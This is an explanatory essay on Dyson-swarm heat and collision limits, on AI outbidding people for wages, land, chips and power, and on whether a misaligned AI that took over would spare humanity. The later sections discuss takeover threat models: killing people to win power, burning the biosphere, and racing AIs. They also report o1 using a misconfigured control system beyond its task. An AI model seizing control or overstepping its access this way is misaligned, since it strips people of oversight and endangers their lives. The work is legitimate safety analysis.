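A complete inner swarm with a hole would have to cut the infrared that reaches Earth by 99.7 per cent to stay within the loose ceiling of 1 watt per square metre of Earth's surface, and by 99.97 per cent to stay within the cautious ceiling of 0.1 watts.

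Keeping the collectors' waste heat away from Earth takes very little energy, because only one part in 2.2 billion of it would have hit Earth, and that part can leave in other directions. A flat radiator gives off no heat in the direction of its edge, so each collector could carry radiators that stayed edge-on to both Earth and the Sun. The difficulty is that they would have to point to within about 0.08 degrees to meet the loose ceiling, and turn continually as Earth and the collectors moved. The backs of the collectors on Earth's side would also need good insulation. From Earth, the swarm would look like a disc 46 degrees across, 86 times as wide as the Sun, and nearly all of it would have to stay cold on the side facing Earth.

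### Collectors beyond Earth's orbit

Collectors outside Earth's orbit never block its sunlight. Peters (2025), in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*, finds that life on Earth could survive a sphere of solar cells only if the sphere were outside Earth's orbit. The model balances the radiation the sphere absorbs against what it emits, and treats the cells as a grey material that absorbs part of the light, with a black outer layer to keep them cool. pv magazine reports that at Earth's distance from the Sun such a sphere would be at about 400 kelvin and could turn at most 25 per cent of sunlight into electricity. That temperature is close to the 394 kelvin at which a black surface radiates 1,361 watts per square metre, the intensity of sunlight at that distance.

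Universe Today's *A Dyson Swarm Made of Solar Panels Would Make Earth Uninhabitable* reports Peters's result that a complete sphere beyond Earth's orbit would warm Earth by 140 K (140 °C). The simple formula gives about the same warming for a sphere 1.2 times as far from the Sun as Earth, and 65 °C for one 2.13 times as far.

Peters's compromise is a partial sphere at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, near the inner edge of the asteroid belt. It covers 22 per cent of the sky as seen from the Sun and converts just under a fifth of the light it catches into electricity. It generates 1.56 × 10^25 W, or 4 per cent of the Sun's output, and warms Earth by less than 3 K.

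The partial sphere needs 1.3 × 10^23 kilograms of silicon, almost twice the mass of the Moon. That would cover the collecting area in a layer 0.2 millimetres thick, similar to today's solar cells. Silicon makes up about a quarter of ordinary rock, so supplying it would take roughly 5 × 10^23 kilograms of rock, more than the mass of Mercury. Thinner cells would need proportionally less silicon and rock.

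The estimate of under 3 K may be too low. If the panels radiated equally from both faces, Earth would receive about 27 watts per square metre of infrared, which would warm it by 8 °C according to the simple formula. Peters's result therefore seems to require panels that send most of their heat outwards, which the black layer would help them do. The result also appears to come from a balance of radiation alone, without feedbacks. A change that warms Earth by 3 °C in the simple formula warms it by more than 7 °C when feedbacks are included.

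Peters's limit is 4 per cent, whereas the argument about the hole suggests that an owner could take 99.99 per cent of the light and still spare Earth. The hole argument covers only the shade from collectors inside Earth's orbit, not their heat. Peters's sphere casts no shade on Earth, so its size depends entirely on how much heat Earth can tolerate.

A special inner coating could reduce the heat from a partial sphere, because infrared would escape through the open parts. It would not help with a complete sphere, because the trapped infrared would build up until it was as intense as the radiation from a black surface at the same temperature. The only remedy would be a larger, cooler sphere. To add no more than 1 watt per square metre to Earth, the sphere would have to be about 37 times as far from the Sun as Earth is, well beyond Neptune.

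The 4 per cent limit applies to Peters's design but not to an inner swarm, whose heat travels outwards and can be aimed to miss Earth. The swarm's owner could collect far more sunlight by aiming the heat this way, but Earth would then depend on the aiming never failing.

### What happens when collectors fail

A swarm that protects Earth when new might not do so for long, because collectors fail. If 1 per cent of the collectors in a complete inner swarm stopped responding, they would no longer turn edge-on in the column or aim their heat. Earth would lose 1 per cent of its sunlight and warm by about 0.8 °C, as it would with a 1 per cent swarm that had no hole. If the collectors kept turning but their radiators lost their aim, a failure in only 0.3 per cent of collectors would cause the same warming. With billions of collectors, some would always be failing, so the owner would have to repair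 or remove them faster than they broke.

Dead collectors also drift, because the planets pull on them and sunlight pushes them. Lacki (2025) describes how Jupiter's gravity can turn a steeply tilted circular orbit into a long ellipse and back again, in a cycle that takes about 150,000 years at Earth's distance from the Sun. Orbits that were once separate then cross. Very light collectors would drift off course much sooner, because sunlight pushes them harder relative to their mass.

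Collisions would turn a local failure into a general one. Lacki estimates that a satellite built somewhat more strongly than today's would break up if something hit it at 0.3 kilometres per second. Collectors at Mercury's distance orbit at 48. If all the orbits became random, the average time before a collector hit another would be roughly

orbital period ÷ (2π × fraction of the sphere covered)

The collision time is 14 days for a complete swarm at Mercury's distance and about four years for one that covers 1 per cent. Fragments from each collision then hit other collectors, so the destruction speeds up. In Lacki's simulations, a complete swarm at Earth's distance could break apart in little more than two days once its orbits were random.

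A swarm could delay this if each group of collectors orbited at its own distance from the Sun and neighbouring groups had orbits with nearly the same tilt. Early collisions would then be slow, but they can still knock collectors into new orbits, so Lacki expects the disorder to spread unless someone keeps correcting it.

The debris could do more harm than the swarm did. A flat sheet hides most of its own material from the Sun, and grinding it up exposes that material. Suppose the collectors weigh 100 grams per square metre and break down into grains a thousandth of a millimetre in radius. By Lacki's formula, the dust could block light over about 30 times the area of the original sheets. Even a 1 per cent swarm, if it all turned to dust at once and the dust spread evenly, would block

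1 − e^(−0.32) ≈ 27 per cent

of the sunlight. Light pressure would blow the finest grains out of the solar system in about one orbit, or three months at Mercury's distance, but coarser pieces would stay and keep producing more. A few months at three-quarters of normal sunlight would probably ruin harvests around the world.

Hovering collectors would be safer in this respect. Lacki (2026) notes that a loss of steering or reflectivity could upset the balance that holds them up. A collector at Mercury's distance that lost nearly all its support would fall into the Sun in about 16 days and would leave no debris between the Sun and Earth unless it hit something on the way.

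## What happens when prices divide the resources

Under present institutions, owners of copper, land and electricity sell to whoever pays most, and prices rise until buyers want no more than there is. Nobody decides how much AI should get. This has the advantage that people adjust to scarcity without a central plan. When copper is expensive, recycling becomes worthwhile, companies open new mines and builders use more aluminium. But a price reflects only what people can pay, so a family that needs 500 watts and has no money has no effect on it.

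Dividing resources by price also depends on everyone buying what they want instead of taking it. Even if AI systems and their owners respect property, people and wildlife could end up with too little.

### Trade with a better producer

Optimists often appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or 50 repairs, and a person can produce 1 design or 2 repairs. The AI gives up two designs for each repair it makes, while the person gives up only half a design.

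At a price of one design per repair, both sides gain. A person who works ten hours can sell 20 repairs for 20 designs, twice as many as they could make themselves in that time. The AI spends 12 minutes making those designs, whereas the repairs would have taken it 24.

But the person can never earn more than 40 designs for ten hours of work, because the AI's owner would have the AI do the repairs if each one cost more than two designs. A day's food and energy may cost more than that. If they cost 50 designs, the person cannot live on any price the owner would accept, even though every trade still leaves both of them better off. *Why I'm worried about job loss* argues more generally that comparative advantage does not determine the level of wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

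Yudkowsky illustrates this with horses. The textbook arithmetic assumes that each party's labour will continue to exist, but a horse's work may be worth less than the hay it needs to live. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960.

### Would scarce computing power keep people employed?

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, argues that people could keep well-paid work even if AI became better at every task. His argument depends on a limit that applies to AI but not to people, and computing power is the obvious candidate. In Smith's example, the same amount of computing power can provide either a medical appointment worth $1,000 or engineering work worth $2,000. A human doctor still gets the job, even though the doctor's appointment is worth only $200, because using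 the AI for it would mean giving up the more valuable engineering work.

The doctor's position depends on the engineering being worth $2,000, however. If it were worth only $900, an AI appointment could sell for $900 and leave the patient $100 better off. To compete, the human doctor would have to charge $100 or less. If the engineering were worth $800, the doctor would have to work for nothing. Smith expects that as AI makes society richer, people will instead find more valuable uses for it, so using it for ordinary jobs will become ever more wasteful.

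Smith accepts that horses are a worrying precedent. Their feed became cheaper, but city land for stables and the human time to look after them became more valuable for other purposes. Energy could be the equivalent for people, because AI needs it too. If more energy could always produce more AI, AI's owners might bid the price beyond what people could afford. Smith points out that agricultural companies already take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short.

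Famines are the worst examples. In Bengal in 1943, the price of rice roughly tripled in six months while farm wages lagged far behind, and two to three million people died. The economist Amartya Sen argued that the province had almost as much food as usual, though historians still dispute his claim.

Smith thinks governments would prevent such an outcome, and doubts that energy will be the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory has doubled about every four years while energy prices have changed little, so something other than energy must be making chips expensive. But in a new introduction to the post, republished in 2026, Smith called for laws to stop data centres taking too much energy and land.

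A rough calculation shows how much depends on the cost of chips. Suppose an AI can do a person's work on 1 kilowatt, as in the 8 TW case. No employer would pay a person more per hour than the AI costs. If electricity were the only cost, an hour's wage would buy 1 kilowatt-hour. Over a working year of 1,800 hours, that averages

1 kW × 1,800 h ÷ 8,760 h ≈ 205 W

Decent living with food made by microbes takes about 985 watts, nearly five times the 205 watts the wage would buy if chips cost nothing. At present, though, an AI chip costs about four times as much as the electricity it uses. If that ratio held, the wage would buy about 1 kilowatt, just enough to live on. Cheaper chips would push that figure down towards 205 watts. The 1-kilowatt figure is very uncertain, and people have expenses besides energy, but the calculation supports Smith's claim that scarce chips would protect wages. It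 also suggests that the protection would not last if chips became easy to make.

Steve Newman, in his reply to Smith, *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, argues that the principle relies on simplifications that fail under conditions very different from those it was made for. One difference is that AI workers can be manufactured, unlike the workers in a country that trades cloth for wine.

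### What the economic models assume

Korinek (2021) similarly concludes that where AI can replace workers, competition holds their pay down to the cost of the machines, which may be less than a person needs to live on. Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz model this by treating human and machine labour as interchangeable. In the short run, each extra machine lowers the wages of existing workers by exactly as much as it raises the income of people who own capital. If investors can then build more of everything that workers use, wages may recover completely. But if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as land, wages stay lower and the owners of that input collect the gains.

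How far wages fall depends on how important the scarce input is. In a standard simplified model, natural resources receive a fixed share *s* of all income, and

output ∝ (natural resources)^*s* × (labour and capital)^(1−*s*)

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) puts the share at about 5 per cent worldwide today. The table shows what happens if labour and capital both grow a thousandfold while natural resources stay fixed. AI could add that much labour to a population of ten billion within the loose heat ceiling of 510 TW only if it ran on about 50 watts per brain-equivalent instead of 1 kilowatt.

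| Change after thousandfold growth | Resource share of 5 per cent | Resource share of 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Total output | × 708 | × 126 |
| Rent per hectare | × 708 | × 126 |
| Wage, measured in goods | × 0.71 | × 0.13 |
| Land that a wage can rent | × 0.001 | × 0.001 |

If land has a fixed 5 per cent share, wages fall by 29 per cent when measured in goods in general, but they rent only a thousandth as much land. The 2,000 square metres of cropland that the average person now uses would cost about $80 a year at today's American rents, and about $57,000 after a 708-fold increase. At the higher rent, land for the 13 square metres of solar panels needed to make microbial food would cost about $370 a year, so people without land would have a strong reason to eat food made from electricity. These figures assume that land's share stays fixed. If other inputs could not easily replace land,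 its share would rise and wages would fall further.

Restrepo (2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion in *We Won't be Missed*. The model assumes that AI can eventually do all work, that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive. Wages then settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, yet workers as a group earn more than they did before AI. To prove that they earn more, Restrepo imagines moving some workers into a zone without AI, where they produce what they always did. If they produced more there than they added to the AI economy, the market would be using them inefficiently, which the model rules out.

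But the zone would need farmland and fuel, and would have to outbid AI for them. Restrepo acknowledges that the proof holds only if computing power and human skill are the only scarce inputs. Otherwise, it guarantees only that combined wages and rents will rise. Restrepo takes some comfort in people owning the land as well as their labour, but a tenant whose wages fall gains nothing from a landlord's higher rents. Restrepo also expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. Space could eventually provide more energy, though perhaps only decades after demand on Earth has grown.

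Even if wages rose, they would become a small part of total income. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income can be no larger than the human share of all computing power, with brains and machines counted together. If machines had as much computing power as humanity, labour would receive at most half of income. With ten billion people and 510 TW of AI, the limit would be about 2 per cent. In rich countries today, labour receives 60 to 80 per cent.

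### Owning instead of earning

Trammell and Patel argue that if robots could do all the work, nearly all income would go to people who own capital. Until now, machines have needed workers, so when the rich invested more, the return on each machine fell and wages rose. Extra investment would no longer raise wages if machines didn't need workers.

Wealth is much less evenly spread than income. The Gini coefficient, the usual measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for American incomes, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, and 42 per cent own no shares. The poorest half hold about half of their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house produces nothing that an automated economy would need, and usually stands on very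 little land.

By their figures, the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres (1.6 square kilometres) of pasture in Montana. Solar farms like those already built would supply almost 9 megawatts from that land, enough for nearly 9,000 AIs at 1 kilowatt each. Either land is underpriced, or buyers don't expect AI to need much of it for a long time.

The conclusion about ownership depends on full automation, secure property rights and little redistribution through taxes. Trammell and Patel also expect inequality to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. This prediction is less certain because it depends on how families and governments behave over generations.

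In a very unequal but enormous economy, even a tiny share of income could buy plenty of most things. Pueyo points out that food might be an exception. If land or energy limited the food supply while the rest of the economy grew, a tiny share of income might buy only a tiny share of the food. Someone who owned enough farmland could still eat, however high the rent rose. Someone who owned a fixed fraction of all companies could keep paying the higher rent, because their income would rise with output. People who relied on wages would have neither protection. Owners could lose theirs by selling, which is one argument for shares that people cannot sell.

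Wildlife has no wages and owns nothing, so it keeps land only where nobody else wants it or where people pay or pass laws to protect it. Lucas Joppa and Alexander Pfaff found in 2009 that countries tend to put protected areas on high, steep or remote land, where there is little pressure to clear it. Demand for solar power could make some of that land valuable, especially in deserts.

Conservationists would find it hard to outbid other bidders for land. A 2020 estimate put world spending on biodiversity at no more than $143 billion a year, which would be $19 a hectare if it were spread over half the world's land. American solar developers often pay around $2,500 a hectare in yearly rent. They want only a small part of the land today, but wildlife would be in a weak position if they wanted much more.

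### Memory chips

Companies buying memory chips for AI are already outbidding other buyers. In December 2026 the market research firm IDC estimated that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders take about half of the available capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7 per cent in 2026 and by another 16.5 per cent in 2027, to $682. It expects sales to fall from 1.27 billion phones in 2025 to 953 million in 2027.

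Cheap phones account for much of the loss, so the people AI outbids are mainly those with the least to spend. Makers sold 533 million phones for under $200 in 2025, and IDC expects them to sell only about 180 million in 2027. Li (2026) also reports in *AI memory crunch hits smartphones and PCs, splitting winners from losers* that the shortage is widening the gap between premium brands and makers that depend on cheaper devices.

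The rise in the average price overstates how much any particular phone's price has gone up. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) explains that the average rises when cheap models disappear, even if no other price changes. Phones under $200 made up 42 per cent of sales in 2025 and are forecast to make up 19 per cent in 2027. If they cost $130 on average, this change alone would raise the overall average from about $455 to $585, which is more than half of the expected increase. This estimate somewhat overstates the effect, because some phones leave the group only because their own price rises above $200. Gangwar reports that IDC expects every major brand to raise prices by 10 to 30 per cent.

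These are also forecasts, and they keep changing. In August, *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026* (Popal, Jeronimo and Reith, 2026) forecast a larger fall in sales for the year than the 14 per cent IDC now predicts.

### Electricity bills

AI companies can pay far more for electricity than they do now. An H100 chip rented at $2 an hour, a typical price in 2025, would earn about $17,500 a year. The chip itself costs $6,000 a year. Leaving aside buildings and staff, its owner could pay about 65 cents per kilowatt-hour before losing money, a price few households could pay for long.

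In parts of the United States, data centres have raised costs. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, holds auctions to make sure enough power stations will be available. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for 2024–25 to $270 for the following year. PJM's independent monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres, including some not yet built. The data centres' share is about $140 for each person in the region, though businesses pay much of it.

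Elsewhere, electricity prices have fallen as demand grew. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory compared American states between 2019 and 2024 and found that prices tended to rise less where demand grew faster. In North Dakota, where data centres helped push demand up by almost 40 per cent, the price fell by about 3 cents per kilowatt-hour after inflation. In California, where demand shrank, the price rose by more than 6 cents, though much of that increase came from wildfire costs and rooftop solar subsidies.

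A new data centre can lower electricity bills because much of the cost of a grid is fixed. Suppose a network costs $500 million a year and delivers 10 TWh, an average of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that adds 2 TWh of demand and $50 million of annual cost lowers the average to 4.6 cents. If it instead needs new lines and power stations costing $200 million a year, the average rises to 5.8 cents. Data centres are therefore more likely to lower bills where the grid has spare capacity, and to raise them once it runs out. In 2024, auditors for Virginia's legislature found that data centres were paying their full share of costs, but that new infrastructure could still add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040.

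### Why shortages often end

A new memory factory takes several years to build, so a sudden rise in demand raises prices much faster than output. High prices then pay for new factories, which sometimes produce too much. Memory prices more than doubled between 2016 and 2018, then fell by more than half by the end of 2019. IDC expects the shortage to ease in the second half of 2028, though Gangwar also cites industry sources who think it could last until 2029 or 2030.

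Metals have followed a similar pattern. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, and all five were. Ehrlich would have won over many other ten-year periods, so neither a boom nor a slump in prices is good evidence of a long-run trend.

People can build more memory chips and power stations, so present prices show who loses when AI outbids other buyers but are little guide to how long a shortage will last. But high prices cannot create more land or increase Earth's capacity to shed heat, so users can only economise, find substitutes or move off the planet. If AI's demand reached those limits before AI could expand in space, the shortage would last much longer than a few years.

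## What sparing Earth would cost a powerful AI, and whether it would pay

Prices matter only while AIs and their owners pay for what they take. Suppose a superintelligence, or a group of them, has seized effectively all power on Earth. It no longer has to buy land or electricity from anyone, so people and other species get only what it leaves them. Such an AI would be misaligned, meaning its aims conflict with what its developers and users intended. It might still spare Earth if it would give up little by doing so and had some reason to.

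### The price of each option

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, estimates what share of reachable resources an AI would give up to preserve humans. Reachable resources are all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever get to, including in other galaxies. Scanning people's brains and keeping them as stored data or simulations would require the smallest share, about a trillionth. Keeping living people in shelters while industry ruins the planet around them would require more, and leaving Earth intact would require more still, but probably less than a billionth.

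The energy people would use accounts for hardly any of this loss. At 1 kilowatt each, eight billion people in shelters would need 8 TW, or one part in 48 trillion of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of at least 10^21 stars within reach. The AI would mainly lose time. If it built as fast as it could, it would soon overheat Earth or dig up its surface. To keep people alive, it would have to pause until everyone was in a shelter, which Greenblatt thinks would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. Leaving Earth intact would mean doing more of the early building in space, which Greenblatt expects would cause a delay of under three years, and probably under one.

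The longer an AI delays, the fewer galaxies it can reach, because the expansion of space is speeding up. Beyond a distance that cosmologists call the event horizon, galaxies are receding too fast for anything sent from Earth now, even light, ever to reach them. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies visible in long telescope exposures like the Hubble Deep Field are already beyond it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts the horizon at 16.5 billion light years from Earth. About 20 billion galaxies lie inside it, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can observe.

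Light that leaves Earth a year from now will end up about one light year short of where light leaving today would, measured in present distances. The radius of the reachable region therefore shrinks by one light year a year. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so it shrinks three times as fast in proportion:

3 × 1 ÷ (16.5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.8 × 10^-10 a year

That is one part in 5.5 billion. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives a figure close to this, one part in five billion. Spacecraft slower than light would not get as far, but each year of delay would reduce their reach by about the same proportion. The table uses Ord's rate, and its last column shows what each share of a $170 billion fortune would be.

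| Delay | Share of reachable resources lost | Stars lost | Same share of $170 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 part in 900 billion | 1 billion | $0.19 |
| 1 month | 1 part in 60 billion | 17 billion | $2.80 |
| 1 year | 1 part in 5 billion | 200 billion | $34 |
| 3 years | 1 part in 1.7 billion | 600 billion | $100 |
| 100 years | 1 part in 50 million | 20 trillion | $3,400 |

So Greenblatt is right that even a three-year delay would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could have. The estimate of a trillionth for stored people looks too low, because it allows less than two days to scan everyone. In the discussion below the notes, Greenblatt says scanning people and sheltering them would cause comparable delays.

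A month for the shelters also seems optimistic. If each person's shelter and equipment weighed 38 tonnes, the amount of material one person needs for decent living, the total for eight billion people would be 3 × 10^14 kilograms. At 10 megajoules per kilogram, roughly between the figures for concrete and steel, an industry using 510 TW would need ten weeks to make this material, even if it made nothing else. The shelters would also have to keep people alive without a biosphere, and nobody has yet built a system that can do this for even a village.

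The estimate for an intact Earth assumes that industry in space can grow very quickly. If it grew slowly, the delay could be decades or even a century. But the loss from a century's delay would still be only one part in 50 million, so a powerful AI would give up very little by sparing Earth even if the timetable were badly wrong.

Even if the AI gave people the entire Sun for good, it would lose only about one star in 10^21, as much as it would lose by waiting a sixth of a millisecond. Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits, but the Sun uses only about one part in 75 billion of its hydrogen a year. Ord warns that the standard model of an accelerating universe could be wrong. If the expansion is not accelerating, galaxies might never pass out of reach, and the AI would lose even less by waiting.

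### When a month is expensive

These estimates are for an AI that values resources equally whenever it gets them. If it valued them 5 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would lose it 0.4 per cent of everything it wanted, 250 million times the loss without discounting. Even a discount of about 0.001 per cent a year would raise the loss from a month's delay to one part in a million.

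Greenblatt points out that impatience would also make a takeover less attractive. If taking over is slow, much of the value to an impatient AI would be gone by the time it finished, so it would have more reason to make a deal with people instead.

A race between AIs could further increase the resources an AI loses by sparing Earth. Suppose two equally large AIs each double their industry every year, and one pauses for a month to build shelters. Its rival ends up 6 per cent larger. If they later divide everything according to size, the one that paused gets 48.6 per cent instead of 50, losing about 3 per cent of its resources. Most of that goes to the rival, so the AIs as a group lose little. They could avoid the problem by all agreeing to wait, but they would have to trust one another or be able to check that the others were waiting.

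In a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says conflict of this kind is the most likely reason humanity would die after a takeover. Soares expects few long fights over resources because a single AI could probably gain a decisive lead quickly. If so, the winner could wait, and it would lose little by sparing Earth. Soares still expects it to destroy Earth, because losing little by sparing something is not a reason to spare it.

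### Why a negligible cost might go unpaid

Yudkowsky makes this point with Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, whose fortune was then about $170 billion. Earth receives one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77. Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford it. He might spend it on something he wanted, but the size of his fortune would explain very little about why he bought it.

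The right dollar amount for the analogy is debatable. A hole to let sunlight reach Earth would take up one part in 73,000 of a swarm of solar collectors at Mercury's distance from the Sun. That is equivalent to $2.3 million, though the figure would be lower if collectors farther out caught the light that missed Earth. A month's delay in reaching other galaxies would be equivalent to only $2.80. Yudkowsky's argument would be the same whatever the amount, even one cent.

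Random generosity would not help much either. Arnault could give away $77 about 2.2 billion times, but there are far more than 2.2 billion ways to spend $77. The book supplement *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?* makes the same point with a pile of forty-one stones, which almost nobody keeps at home although anyone could. Most people also never give sugar to the nearest anthill, though a little would keep it well fed. An AI would spare the 800 gigawatts in people's food only if it preferred that to every other use of the power.

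Trade might not save people, because comparative advantage does not guarantee that their work will earn enough to live on. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares adds two reasons why an indifferent AI might want people gone. One is that it could burn the biosphere for energy. Soares recalls, without having checked, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that the same area receives from sunlight in a day.

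Yinon Bar-On and colleagues estimated in 2018 that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning it all would release about 2 × 10^22 joules. The plants on an average square metre of land hold about as much energy as the sunlight that falls there in a week. Burning the whole biosphere would run a 510 TW industry for 16 months, but a complete Dyson swarm would collect as much energy in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Doing so would therefore be tempting only early on, while the AI was still short of power. Christiano calls the gain a rounding error compared with the time saved by not having to protect the climate.

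Soares's other reason is that people who have built one superintelligence could build another, and killing them might be easier than watching them forever. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, replies in the same discussion that several AI guards for every person would not use much more energy than the people themselves, and could also look after the habitat. Even at 1 kilowatt per guard, ten guards for each of eight billion people would take 80 TW, or one part in five trillion of the Sun's output. The guards would have to succeed for as long as people lived, but they would outnumber people and have far better technology.

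Yudkowsky recognises that the argument also requires at least one AI that wants all the sunlight, since an AI content with a few gigawatts would have no reason to surround the Sun. If an AI escaped, ran on a small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would regard it as a failure and build another. Companies want AIs that persist with hard problems, and an unambitious AI might build a more ambitious one to do its work.

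Yudkowsky's example is o1, a model that OpenAI released in 2024. In a security exercise, o1 had to break into a computer program and retrieve hidden text, but the program had failed to start. The model found a misconfigured control system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and made that copy print the text. Such persistence at a set task is very different from wanting every star, because a model could persist until it finished and then stop. The argument is stronger when it relies on the number of AIs, because if many developers build many superintelligences, a single one with an open-ended goal might be enough.

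### How little concern would be enough

Christiano accepts that an AI might not care about people at all and might kill them for resources. But if sparing them takes between a billionth and a trillionth of the resources the AI will eventually have, very slight concern would be enough to save them. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and Christiano thinks most societies would spend much more than that on preserving nature, treating fictional characters well, or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

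The world actually spends up to $143 billion a year on biodiversity, more than a billion times as much. Arnault also spends money on things that are not in his financial interest. In 2019, for example, his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild Notre-Dame cathedral. Yet species keep dying out, mainly because saving them means giving up land that people want. The way people treat weaker creatures therefore supports Christiano's argument only where protecting them requires little sacrifice. Greenblatt also notes that people and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, because even a small task takes attention. An AI running a vast industrial expansion might be better at handling such priorities.

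Christiano also argues that training might lead an AI to care slightly about people. Training is messy, and humans would be prominent in it because they write most of the text and give the instructions. Christiano could accept a 50 per cent chance that such an AI cares slightly about people, but not one as low as 10 per cent. Soares thinks that making an AI care even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as giving it good values.

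An AI with a slight concern for humanity might still prefer an improved version of it, or an imitation that takes fewer resources. Soares compares this with people who want to preserve nature but would change it to end the suffering of wild animals. If tiny preferences decide what happens to Earth, a tiny preference for turning it into something else matters as much as one for leaving it alone.

An AI that cared about people would not necessarily care about the rest of the biosphere. Greenblatt says that an AI with only a small motive to keep people alive might still boil the oceans and house people in shelters. One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI that cared about whales and chimpanzees as much as people would have to give up much more. Saving most wild species would probably mean leaving Earth intact, so they would survive only if the AI valued them for their own sake or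 if people who wanted to keep them had some influence.

### A fraction or an amount

Another commenter argues that an AI's slight concern for Earth would usually achieve nothing. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, unless they want variety, rather than spending 1 per cent of their budget on apples. Similarly, an AI that put some value on Earth would still give it up if the same resources could produce something it valued more.

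Greenblatt replies that caring slightly can also mean being willing to spend a tiny fraction of one's resources on something, however rich one turns out to be. Two simple formulas show how much depends on this. Let N be the number of stars the AI will end up with. A month's delay costs 17 billion of them, or 1.7 × 10^-11 of the total. One AI might measure success as

N + V if it spares Earth, or N if it does not

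It would spare Earth only if V were more than 17 billion stars. It could value Earth and everyone on it as highly as a million other solar systems and still let them die. Another AI might measure success as

log N + w if it spares Earth, or log N if it does not

Here the loss from a month's delay is only 1.7 × 10^-11, because it depends on the proportional change in N. This AI would spare Earth if w, its concern for Earth, were any greater than that.

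The logarithm is only the simplest case. Greenblatt assumes only that the AI's concern does not shrink to nothing when it learns how large the universe is, not that extra galaxies become less valuable to it. People often behave this way. Greenblatt suggests that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on a planet to gain one more galaxy, but agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would have no special reason to keep people.

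Critics in the discussion object that this generalises from human beings, whose respect for others evolved among creatures of roughly equal power. One thinks that concern for a fixed fraction resembles a human failure to take large numbers seriously, which a more capable mind would have outgrown. But an AI may respect people's wish to stay alive because, like most people, it regards killing as something it does not do, which involves no mistake about numbers. That attitude is common in the human writing AIs learn from, so some of it could plausibly remain. No experiment has shown whether it would survive once an AI could redesign itself.

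### Payment from elsewhere

An AI that didn't care about people might still spare them because someone else valued them. If it later met aliens who valued humans, it could sell them living people or stored scans of people. Some philosophers also take seriously "acausal trade", in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. On this view, a powerful civilisation that cared about people could do something the AI wanted in some far-off place, in return for the AI sparing people here.

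In a similar argument, Christiano suggests that people who did control their AI could simulate AIs that wrongly believe they have taken over, and offer them resources if they behave kindly. An AI that could not rule out being in such a simulation might spare Earth for that reason, since it would be giving up so little.

Greenblatt relies somewhat more on trade than on the AI's own kindness. He gives about a 75 per cent chance that trade would make sparing people worthwhile, provided the AI cares about acausal trade and nobody offers more for a different outcome. Soares objects that distant benefactors would have countless other uses for their resources, and that any help would come from their compassion, not from clever reasoning by the AI. The benefactors might also prefer frozen scans to living people. All these arguments depend on guesses about beings that no one has observed, and an AI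 might have to decide before it knew any more about them than people do.

### Would machines need the biosphere?

James Lovelock, the scientist who proposed that life helps keep Earth habitable, argued in his 2019 book *Novacene* that intelligent machines would have to preserve living things because life keeps the planet cool. This reason for hope doesn't depend on kindness or trade. Plants and microbes speed up the weathering of rock, which removes carbon dioxide from the air. David Schwartzman and Tyler Volk estimated in 1989 that without this effect Earth might now be 15 to 45 °C warmer.

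The cooling from weathering is real, but an AI could replace it by shading Earth, which would work much faster. Weathering changes the climate over hundreds of thousands of years, while AI's waste heat could become a problem within decades. An AI that wanted a cold planet for its computers would do best with far less light than plants need. Its chips could also tolerate more heat than most plants can.

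Lovelock's argument also applies only while the machines stay on Earth. Even then, it gives them a reason to keep enough plants and microbes to regulate the climate, but no reason to keep people.

### Estimates of how many people would die

Greenblatt combines these considerations into rough probabilities, assuming that misaligned AI has taken over. "Death" here includes changing people against their will so drastically that they would consider it as bad as dying, but not turning them into simulations with their consent.

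| Cause | Chance of extinction | Wider toll |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15 per cent | 25 per cent chance that a high fraction of people die |
| AI wants people dead or drastically changed | 4 per cent | 8 per cent chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5 per cent | About 25 per cent of people die on average |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industrial expansion has not already caused extinction. Killing people might help a weaker AI win or keep power, so shelters that take few resources to build would offer little protection at that stage. But Greenblatt notes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless.

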